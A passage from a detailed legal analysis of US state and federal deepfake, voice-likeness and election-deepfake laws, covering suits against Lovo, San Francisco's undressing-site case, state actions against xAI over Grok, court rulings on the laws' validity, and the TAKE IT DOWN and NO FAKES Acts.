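|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Two voice actors against Lovo, a voice generator | New York's publicity statute, consumer law, contract, copyright and trademark | Yes, one older than generative AI | Some claims survived in July 2025; bankruptcy paused the case in May 2026 |
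| August 2024 | San Francisco's city attorney against undressing sites | State and federal laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography; unfair competition law | Yes | Two settlements; 11 sites shut in California |
| January 2026 | California's attorney general against xAI | Deepfake pornography statute, criminal law and unfair competition law | Yes, in a letter | Investigation |
| January 2026 | People shown in Grok's images against xAI (proposed class action) | Missing safeguards | Unclear | Dispute over moving the case to Texas |
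| March 2026 | Children against xAI (proposed class action, *Doe 1 v. X.AI*) | Sexual images made from their photographs | Unclear | Amended complaint in July |
| July 2026 | Two Arkansas families against xAI | Sexual images of their daughters | Unclear | No ruling known |
| November 2026 | Virginia against SpaceX, X and xAI | Consumer protection act | No | Newly filed |
| November 2026 | Oregon against SpaceX, X and xAI | Unlawful trade practices act | No | Newly filed |

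Three of these eight actions clearly use a state likeness or deepfake law against a company that offers the tool. One is only a letter, Lovo went bankrupt in another, and two of the San Francisco defendants settled in the third. No court in these cases is known to have ruled, over a developer's objection, that its generator broke such a law.

### Two voice actors and an older statute

In 2019 and 2020, anonymous buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid the New York voice actors Linnea Sage $400 and Paul Lehrman $1,200 for recordings. Sage's buyer said her test scripts were for internal use only, and Lehrman's buyer promised to use his recordings only for academic research. The actors allege that both buyers worked for Lovo, and that Lovo turned the recordings into stock voices named "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow". They say they found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a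 podcast he had never recorded.

In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken let the actors pursue their contract claims, their claims under New York's publicity and consumer laws, and Sage's copyright claim over the use of her original recording. He dismissed most of the other claims. These included the copyright claims over the cloned voices, which failed because copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling settled what the law covers without deciding what Lovo did.

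The publicity claim relies on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which let living people sue anyone who uses their voice or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections could not cover digital replicas of living people because New York had written a separate rule for replicas of dead performers. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the legislature did not need to add a rule for the living because New York's highest court had already applied the older sections to computer-generated images of them. Lovo's argument could come up wherever a state adds an AI rule alongside an older likeness law, which may be why California's legislature called SB 1111 a clarification.

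New York's statute applies only to uses within the state, but Oetken found it enough that the actors alleged Lovo had many customers there and had not excluded New York from its advertising. Keeping the voices out of New York might therefore have protected Lovo from this claim. The statute also has a one-year time limit, which normally runs from first publication. Oetken thought a cloned voice might restart the one-year period, because the model keeps producing new recordings in that voice. If he is right, a developer that keeps offering an old cloned voice cannot rely on the time limit for protection.

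The consumer claim depended on the publicity claim. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, and Oetken reasoned that the promise was misleading if subscribers could themselves be liable under New York law.

Lovo said that it had permission, that the voices sold poorly, and that it had removed both after the actors' lawyers wrote to it in August 2023. The actors say the voices stayed available. If Lovo did remove them, it changed its product nationwide in response to a letter, nine months before the lawsuit began.

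The lawsuit itself has achieved less. The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, and the judge later extended the deadline for gathering facts to 20 January 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed for liquidation on 27 May, which automatically halts lawsuits against it. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. Those liabilities can hardly include a realistic sum for the class action. Even if the actors win, they and the rest of the proposed class would probably have to share whatever remains of Lovo's assets.

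Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under Tennessee's ELVIS Act in 2025 over a commercial. The case is not about AI; according to GW Law, the commercial features a human tribute singer. Symons, the editor of The Licensing Letter, calls it the first case filed under the Act. Because the defendant is an advertiser, the case is unlikely to show how courts will interpret the Act's clause on toolmakers.

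### San Francisco and the undressing sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that use AI to turn photographs of people into fake nudes. City officials described the suit as the first of its kind. This report counts the operators as developers because they offer the tool, although many may run a model that someone else built. Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) lists the laws Chiu invoked, including state bans on deepfake and revenge pornography. The suit is the clearest use so far of a deepfake law against people who run a generator.

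One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed in June 2025 to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), the order bars the company and its owners from operating any website that creates such images. The order does not appear to be limited to California, so a city's lawsuit under California law ended Briver's business everywhere.

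The penalty was a weaker deterrent. According to material that Minnesota legislators received, 16 undressing sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. If Briver's two sites had average traffic for that group, the penalty was less than half a cent per visit over those six months.

The suit later grew, and Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* reports two settlements and 11 websites shut down in California. That wording leaves open whether some sites only blocked Californians, which would leave their tools available in other states.

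Much of the work was finding the operators. Chiu's office identified some of them by contacting the search and payment companies they used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* places some of the companies in Britain and Estonia. A person whose face appeared on one of these sites could not easily trace the operators this way. In the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), lawyers said the litigation could bring free-speech challenges. Briver's settlement left that question unresolved, so other defendants can still raise it.

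Chiu has since turned to larger companies. In July 2026 his office told Apple and Google to remove undressing apps from their stores. Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026) reports an official estimate that the companies had probably made millions in fees from the apps. Both companies are easy to locate and have reputations to protect, and either can remove an app for users in every state.

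### Attorneys general and Grok

The states had early warning about Grok. In August 2025 a coalition of 15 groups asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine, and the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) repeated the request on 5 January. By then X users were using the tool to digitally undress strangers. Virginia and Oregon sued 15 months after the first request.

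California acted faster but less formally. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), dated 16 January, cites the state's deepfake pornography statute, which AB 621 had just strengthened. The letter demanded that xAI stop creating non-consensual sexual images and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation, the part of the law most likely to apply to a general-purpose generator. It gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. X had announced its limits on the Grok account two days earlier, so the letter did not cause them, although the investigation California had opened that week may have contributed.

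Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI the same month. The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that the company's first measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images, and asked how xAI would make sure the measures worked. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said it was encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet.

By November, xAI had become part of SpaceX and taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, Rankin reports. The state says users could still make sexualised images of real people through Grok's separate app and website after X introduced limits in January. It also alleges that the model's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage.

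Neither state needed a deepfake law to sue, because a consumer protection act lets a state sue a company over what it told the public. The claim is also simpler to prove, since Virginia can compare xAI's public statements with what Grok did, without tracing each image to its maker as Arkansas would have to. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued, which suggests that they had tried Grok themselves.

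This approach works only against a company that has promised to be safe. An undressing app that advertises exactly what it does has not misled anyone about its safeguards. A developer that loses such a case could also comply by promising less, without improving its filters. Oregon's lawsuit partly addresses these problems. According to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the state also accuses the companies of failing to disclose known risks and of "unconscionable" practices. Popular AI explains that the second claim covers offering Grok with inadequate safeguards, whatever the companies said about it. That comes close to Arkansas's duty to have reasonable safeguards, but Oregon's legislature did not have to pass a deepfake law to create it.

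The company says that sexual images of children and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says "bad actors" deliberately got around its protections, which it promptly tightened, and it wants the authorities to prosecute them. In July it sued a South Carolina man, which is consistent with that position. Suing a user may discourage others, but it does not change the generator.

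### What victims can use

Private plaintiffs have fewer options than the states. The January class action accuses xAI of failing to implement safeguards against sexual deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), so it seems closer to a defective-product complaint than a claim under a deepfake statute. Three Tennessee teenagers filed *Doe 1 v. X.AI* in March, and the suit had five child plaintiffs by July. A British MP has also sued, as has the mother of one of Musk's children, according to the Associated Press' *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company* (2026).

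Few of the new statutes could have helped these plaintiffs. Minnesota's ban took effect after all these suits had begun, and Tennessee's law on tools is criminal. Arkansas's statute best describes the Arkansas families' situation, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The main exception is California's AB 621, which victims can sue under themselves.

Much of the January case has concerned procedure. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI wants to make the four plaintiffs sue in Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas. xAI says that three of the plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that one of them joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Three judges in the same California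 district have already enforced the Texas clause.

The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user, says that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Terms of service are a poor defence against people who never accepted them, including many of those shown in deepfakes.

xAI also tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. The judge refused on 30 July because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A victim who expected to lose that argument might never sue.

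### What a lawsuit costs a developer

SpaceX's filing for its 2026 share offering gives a rough idea of how seriously the company takes these cases. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which cites May reporting by WIRED, SpaceX set aside a reserve of over half a billion dollars and listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk. The reserve also covers other claims, so Grok's share is unclear, and Minnesota quoted the figure while defending its ban.

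At the statutory maximum, state penalties alone would reach half a billion dollars after 200,000 wilful violations in Virginia ($2,500 each), 20,000 in Oregon ($25,000 each) or 1,000 in Minnesota ($500,000 each). The total in the consumer cases depends on what counts as one violation. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, which could give a far smaller number than counting each image.

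Court orders may matter more than fines because they can last for years and require changes to the product. The order against Briver did both, but Briver ran only two websites, which did one thing. If Oregon won an order about Grok's safeguards, the company could try to limit the changes to Oregon, if the order's wording allowed it. There is some reason to expect a national change, since Musk wrote in January that Grok's rule on nudity followed the "de facto standard in America" and would vary in other regions with their laws. However, the company applied its restrictions for Minnesota's ban only in that state.

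A fixed penalty of $500,000 does little to deter small companies that can go bankrupt or operate anonymously. Lovo's bankruptcy stopped a two-year-old class action within a day, and an anonymous operator may never receive the complaint. Such companies depend on businesses that can pay, such as app stores and payment processors, so AB 621's 30-day notice to suppliers may do more against them than any fine.

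Election deepfake laws place no duty on toolmakers, so they give a plaintiff almost no basis for suing a developer. A state would probably have to rely on its consumer law, and a candidate could more easily sue the person who spread the clip. Developers would therefore probably face few cases even if their generators produced thousands of unlawful election videos.

### Why the cases are a poor sample

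Some violations are more likely to lead to lawsuits than others. Six of the eight actions in the table concern Grok, perhaps because, as Virginia alleges, xAI chose to leave out safeguards that most of its competitors had. But Grok was also unusually easy to sue over, because its name was on the pictures and its owner could pay a judgment. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself on an anonymous forum can seldom identify a company to sue.

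The absence of a lawsuit against a particular image generator is weak evidence that it follows the law. Lawyers paid a share of the winnings look for defendants with money, and attorneys general have limited staff and tend to choose cases that voters have heard of. There is also no public trace when a company settles a complaint before it is filed, or when a developer quietly removes a voice after receiving a letter. The six actions against xAI, though informative about Grok in January 2026, are very little help in estimating how often other developers ignore state deepfake laws.

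## Court rulings on whether the laws are valid

Since 2024 courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, in some cases only for the people who sued, and have left Minnesota's in force. None of these laws imposes a duty on a company just for making a generator. The rulings still matter to developers because judges reviewing a law aimed at toolmakers will face many of the same arguments. Some developers also run large platforms, as Google does with YouTube, and California tried to regulate such platforms directly.

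### California's duties on platforms

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two election deepfake laws on 17 September 2024. One of them, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. The *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes what the law required. A platform had to respond to a user's report of an election deepfake within 36 hours and, if the clip met the statute's definition, remove or label it within 72 hours. It also had to look for copies of anything it had removed. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could sue to force a removal, but the law gave nobody a right to sue over a clip that a platform had removed by mistake.

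X, whose users post about 170 billion times a year, argued that this imbalance would push platforms to remove too much. One of its examples is a five-second clip in which JD Vance, then a vice-presidential candidate, says that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". The words are real but the edit is misleading, and a moderator would have had three days to decide whether the law covered it.

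Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 preempted all of California's AB 2655. Courts treat a decision to keep or remove someone else's post as publishing, which Section 230 protects. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that no part of the law could "be salvaged". The California Senate's judiciary committee had expected a challenge on this ground, but the legislature passed the bill anyway.

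Mendez decided the challenge to AB 2655 under Section 230, so he did not rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble. But in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any similar service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

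California appealed on 19 September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page kept by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the groups behind the challenge. By X's account of the state's position, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion. The state also argues that the law does not make platforms monitor posts and penalises them only for disobeying a statute. This last argument is too broad, since a state could describe almost any liability that way and Section 230 would then block very little. The argument about discretion is also weak, because an order to remove a post overrides the editorial choice that Section 230 protects. Monitoring is a closer question, because platforms mostly had to respond to reports, but the duty to find copies does look like monitoring. Both sides had filed their main briefs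 by March 2026, and MultiState still listed the law as blocked in July.

### California's ban on deceptive election content

The second law, AB 2839, banned people from posting realistic fake audio or video of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Christopher Kohls, a satirist who posts as Mr Reagan, sued minutes after Newsom signed it. Two months earlier, he had released a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Mendez blocked the law on 2 October 2024, 15 days after the signing, and made the block permanent in August 2025.

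In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A fabricated clip of a senator pulling a child out of a river would have been legal, while one of him walking past the child would not. The law also treated speakers differently. Broadcasters, and candidates who made fakes of themselves, could comply by labeling the content, while most other people were banned from distributing it.

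Those distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote, but he found that the ban was not the least restrictive means. The state had compared the ban to fraud and defamation law, where the First Amendment gives speakers much less protection. But fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured, and defamation law limits lawsuits to people whom a falsehood has actually harmed. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it let anyone who received the clip sue.

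Mendez suggested narrower laws. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or fakes that actually intimidate voters, or it could let only the injured candidate sue. He also favoured counter-speech, such as fact-checking and the notes that X's users attach to misleading posts. The plaintiffs' expert had named Grok as another tool for counter-speech.

The ruling is weakest where it relies on counter-speech as an alternative to the law. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, and major platforms failed to label most of the AI-generated posts in Indicator's audit that autumn. Defamation suits are also a weak alternative, since a judgment two years after the vote does little for a candidate who lost. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that California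 had not shown it had explored them.

AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a label saying it had been manipulated. Mendez treated the label as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny to that requirement as well. The required type size would have filled the screen on many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California asked for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures, but he refused because satire is creative work.

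He also found the law too vague. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders could help her with some viewers and hurt her with others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video, although Newsom had publicly said the video should be illegal.

The order only stops two state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a third humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert. Private recipients of covered content can still sue under the statute, at least in theory, and a state judge hearing such a case would not have to follow Mendez's ruling. California seems to have stopped defending AB 2839, because the published appeal briefs concern only AB 2655.

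### Hawaii and Montana

A court also ruled against Hawaii's law on First Amendment grounds, but accounts differ on how final the ruling is. MultiState reports a finding that the law likely violated the First Amendment, wording typical of a temporary order, while Public Citizen lists the law as struck down.

Montana's case is a better test of whether labelling rules are legally safer than bans. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a 2025 law required disclaimers on AI-generated campaign ads within 60 days of an election if they depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the law likely violated the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his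 political committee.

The election was 48 days away, so the law already applied to the ads that Bartel's committee planned to run in legislative races. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the judge thought the committee had good reason to fear enforcement, given complaints during the primary and the response of the state's political practices commissioner. The law still applies to other campaigns in Montana.

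Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a column on the conservative site PJ Media, attributes the injunction to concern about viewpoint discrimination. That fits the statute, which required a label on ads that used AI to attack a candidate but possibly not on ads that used it to flatter one.

### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's election law is harsher than Montana's. It carries criminal penalties, and since 2024 a candidate for state or local office who is guilty of breaking it also forfeits the nomination or seat. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The state can keep enforcing it during the lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

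Kohls lacked standing to sue because he labels his videos as parody. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and the judges held that a video labelled "PARODY" does not meet that definition. Franson had standing because she had reposted Elon Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, but her 16-month delay in asking for an injunction counted against her. Judge Laura Provinzino, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), also found that Franson had partly caused the harm she complained of by voting for the law.

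The two plaintiffs had also agreed to pause their district court case during the appeal because they wanted the appeals court's "guidance" on the constitutional question. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, the appeals judges replied that giving guidance was not their job and that the case could probably have moved towards a final decision during the year the appeal took.

Courts in California and Minnesota read similar statutes differently when they considered the same Harris video. Mendez thought California's law covered it, even though Kohls had called it a parody, because it lacked the disclaimer the statute prescribed. The Minnesota judges thought Minnesota's law did not cover Kohls's labelled version. A clear parody label therefore now seems to put a video outside Minnesota's law, although MultiState counts that law as a ban that applies even with a disclaimer. The judges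 did not decide whether a plain "made with AI" label would do the same for a fake that was not a joke.

X sued separately over the Minnesota law in 2025. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended, but let its Section 230 claim go ahead. In early December, she rejected X's bid to win on that claim because X lacked standing. The statute requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and MediaPost reports that X's own lawyer admitted the company's papers did not show that it had ever spread deepfakes with that intent. X's free-speech claims no longer had to wait once the Eighth Circuit ruled in February.

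### How the three families compare

The evidence only partly supports ranking bans on election content as the easiest laws to defeat in court, labelling rules as slightly safer and intimate-image laws as the safest.

| Kind of law | States' best argument | Challengers' best argument | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election bans | Fakes can mislead voters, and courts accept that honest elections are a compelling interest | They cover satire, use vague tests of harm and replace counter-speech with censorship | California's blocked for three plaintiffs; Minnesota's in force, validity undecided |
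| Election labels | A label informs voters and bans nothing | The state is dictating a speaker's words | Montana's blocked for Bartel and his committee; California's label for satire also failed |
| Intimate images | The person shown did not consent | Broad versions also cover consenting adults and art | Minnesota's nudification ban on hold for xAI during its appeal, with no reasons given |
| Voice and likeness | The law protects a person's control over their own identity | Broad versions could restrict parody and biography | A judge applied New York's older statute to AI voices; no known ruling on whether the newer replica laws are valid |

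Montana lost in court over a labelling rule, so choosing a label over a ban does not make an election law safe. Whether the law targets a particular viewpoint seems to matter more. California and Montana both singled out fakes that hurt a candidate, and Michigan's law has similar wording. Minnesota's law also covers fakes meant to influence an election result, including flattering ones, so it is less open to the viewpoint objection. Mendez criticised California for singling out satire and candidates' own videos when it could have required labels on deceptive content in general. A state could avoid the viewpoint objection by requiring the same short label on every AI-generated political ad, but that would still compel speech.

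The sample is also small, because about 30 states have an election deepfake law and these rulings concern only four. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, and challengers tend to pick the laws they expect to overturn.

Intimate-image laws have an advantage in court over election deepfake laws, mostly because of consent. Politicians have no right to approve criticism of themselves, so their lack of consent matters little in an election case. Making a fake nude of a classmate, however, isn't necessary for taking part in public debate. For this reason, a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's nudification ban probably had a better chance than California's election law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny.

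However, that decision concerned people who share images, and its reasoning may not protect a ban on tools. Minnesota can currently enforce its election law but cannot enforce its nudification ban against xAI, the reverse of what would be expected. Neither outcome is good evidence of which law is valid, because the Eighth Circuit has not ruled on the constitutional question in either case.

Voice and likeness laws have faced the least constitutional litigation. Mendez indirectly gave the older ones some support by listing privacy and defamation claims among the remedies that made AB 2839 unnecessary. A group supporting California had compared AB 2839 to laws against misappropriating a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further.

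### From posters to toolmakers

Most of Mendez's objections would be stronger against a state law that required developers to block election deepfakes. The developer's filter would have to distinguish a joke from a lie before anyone had seen the video. Like a platform under AB 2655, the developer would probably be penalized for blocking too little but not for blocking too much. Satirists who relied on the generator would lose the ability to make the video as well as the right to post it.

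The Section 230 ruling is less useful to toolmakers because AB 2655 dealt with posts that users supplied, and courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated output. A company that both generates and hosts content, as X does with Grok, could win a case about a clip a user uploaded but lose one about a clip its chatbot made.

After Provinzino's ruling against X, a developer that objects to Minnesota's election law would probably have to leave the challenge to its users. The law requires intent to influence an election, so it hardly applies to a company that is indifferent to what its users make, and a company usually can't sue to overturn a law that doesn't threaten it.

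States may find it easier to defend laws that require companies to disclose facts about an AI system. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a judge refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what they train their models on, and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California defends the law as advancing "an important governmental interest", a phrase from a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. If the state wins, it will have a better argument for rules such as the embedded marks in its AI Transparency Act, which apply to a company's product rather than a satirist's video.

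### Which rulings bind other courts

A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, but it can influence people who draft laws. In January 2026, a Vermont Senate committee's file on a bill included a copy of Judge Mendez's 2025 opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Vermont adopted its own election deepfake law two months later.

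Appeals court opinions bind federal district judges throughout the circuit, so the Eighth Circuit's ruling on delay and parody labels applies in seven states. These include Arkansas and Minnesota, whose laws place the clearest duties on toolmakers, and a reasoned Eighth Circuit decision on Minnesota's nudification ban would affect both. The Ninth Circuit covers nine states, and its decision on AB 2655 could settle whether any of them may order platforms to remove election deepfakes.

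The Ninth Circuit has also made broad victories harder to win. In March 2026 it narrowed an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's privacy and safety online. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the industry group challenging the act had not met the demanding standard for a facial challenge to some of its provisions. Mendez had avoided that problem with AB 2839 by holding that the law discriminated by viewpoint in every application.

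### Waiting or building

Companies that wait to comply sometimes avoid the cost entirely. AB 2839 lasted 15 days before Mendez first blocked it. AB 2655 took effect on 1 January 2025, and he struck it down seven months later. A platform that had trained its moderators to recognise several hundred California candidates by then would have gained little from the spending.

After the appeals court revived major provisions of the children's law, companies had only weeks to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Complying With California Kids Code Is Suddenly More Complicated* (2026). Platforms could face a similar rush over AB 2655, because the state's promise not to enforce it lapses if California wins its appeal.

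Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a new law costs a company $400,000. If the company waits, it pays nothing if a court blocks the law in time, but if the law survives, it expects to pay the $400,000 plus $250,000 in penalties. Waiting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of the law being blocked in time is above about 38 per cent. If the expected penalties are $2 million, that chance has to exceed 83 per cent. This suggests why a developer might ignore a doubtful law with small fines but obey Minnesota's nudification ban, which has far larger fines, while hoping that a court will overturn it.

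The contrast between Kohls's quick win in California and Franson's defeat in Minnesota suggests that a company planning to sue has less reason to wait.

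## Federal bills and the argument for preemption

A company that objects to a state law can challenge it in court, as xAI did in Minnesota, or ask Congress to override it. Congress has passed one statute on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a second, the NO FAKES Act, is pending. Broader AI bills that would preempt some state laws have caused more argument, although most of them would leave state deepfake laws in place.

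### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made, and that part took effect immediately. The removal rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, took effect a year later. Platforms must give people a way to report such images, and must remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

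The removal rule covers websites and apps that host users' content. A generator that sends a picture privately to the person who requested it is not hosting it for others, so the Act does not require the generator to refuse the request. If Grok posts the picture in a thread on X, X has to remove it, but only after a victim asks.

The Act has no clause preempting state law. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, describes it as adding to the criminal deepfake laws that almost every state has. A court could still find that a state law conflicts with the Act, but a developer can block nude edits to comply with Minnesota's law and also remove reported images within 48 hours, as the Act requires. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, which may limit state lawsuits over wrongful removal. Otherwise, it sets minimum requirements and leaves state laws on likeness,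 nudification and elections in force.

### What the NO FAKES Act would require

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, but that four senators, including Texas Republican Ted Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Cruz reportedly blocked the bill in November.

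The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-made representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person, which is close to California's definition. Anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the person had not agreed. News, documentary, satire and parody would be exempt under certain conditions. Labelling a replica would not be a defence, so a free, plainly labelled AI cover song that imitates a living singer could violate the federal law, even though California's SB 1111 does not cover it.

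The makers of tools would be liable in three situations:

- The product is "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person or people.
- It has little other commercial use.
- Its seller markets it for that purpose.

Congress used almost the same three tests in its 1998 law on software that breaks digital locks, the law at issue in the DVD cases that Minnesota cites. The bill also has a safe harbour that protects every other toolmaker from liability for the replicas its users publish. The developer of a general voice model would therefore be protected even if users got the model to imitate an actor.

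A cloning service that copies any voice a customer uploads would probably also avoid liability, because nobody designed it around identified people. It is more exposed in Tennessee, where the tool clause does not depend on whether the product is for unauthorised copying. The app with a menu of unlicensed singers would meet all three tests. Its owner, if not a platform, would owe the greater of $25,000 per product or the singers' losses plus its profits. The text is unclear on whether each singer could claim the $25,000 separately.

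The bill would require platforms to remove an unauthorised replica as soon as feasible after a notice, and sites built around user uploads would also have to block matching copies. A platform that made no good-faith effort could owe up to $750,000 per work. The user who posted the material could object by sending a counter-notice with a signature witnessed by a notary, but the platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the counter-notice system was unworkable and that the penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful content. The bill would penalise false notices at $25,000 or more each, a safeguard that California's blocked AB 2655 lacked. However, few satirists will go to a notary to get a post restored, so NetChoice's objection has some force.

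The bill could treat X as either a toolmaker or a platform when Grok replies publicly. It treats material placed on a service "at the direction of" a user as the user's upload. X could argue that a picture Grok posted at a user's request fits that description, so X would have no obligations until it received a notice. Section 230 would not protect X in either case, because the bill is written as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 does not affect such laws.

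### Which state likeness laws would survive it

The revised NO FAKES Act would displace state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness in connection with a digital replica "in an expressive work", a term it does not define. It would preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025 if they concern digital replicas or target distributors of replica tools. It would also preserve claims under statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever those statutes were enacted. The sponsors' summary, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes the bill more broadly, as preempting future state laws on digital replicas.

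| State law | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, including its tool clause | Survives | In force since July 2024 |
| California's AB 1836 and Illinois's HB 4875 | Survive | In force from 1 January 2025, one day before the cutoff |
| New York's section 50-f | Survives in part | An older version predates the cutoff, but the December 2025 changes do not |
| Montana's HB 513 | Mostly survives | Passed after the cutoff, but covers commercial uses, many of them outside expressive works |
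| California's SB 1111 | Mostly survives | Covers goods and advertising |
| Washington's SSB 5886 | Loses its claims over films, songs and similar works | Passed in 2026 |
| Utah's tool clauses | Unclear | Passed after the cutoff, but aimed at commercial copying |
| State election deepfake laws | Survive | Named in the exceptions |

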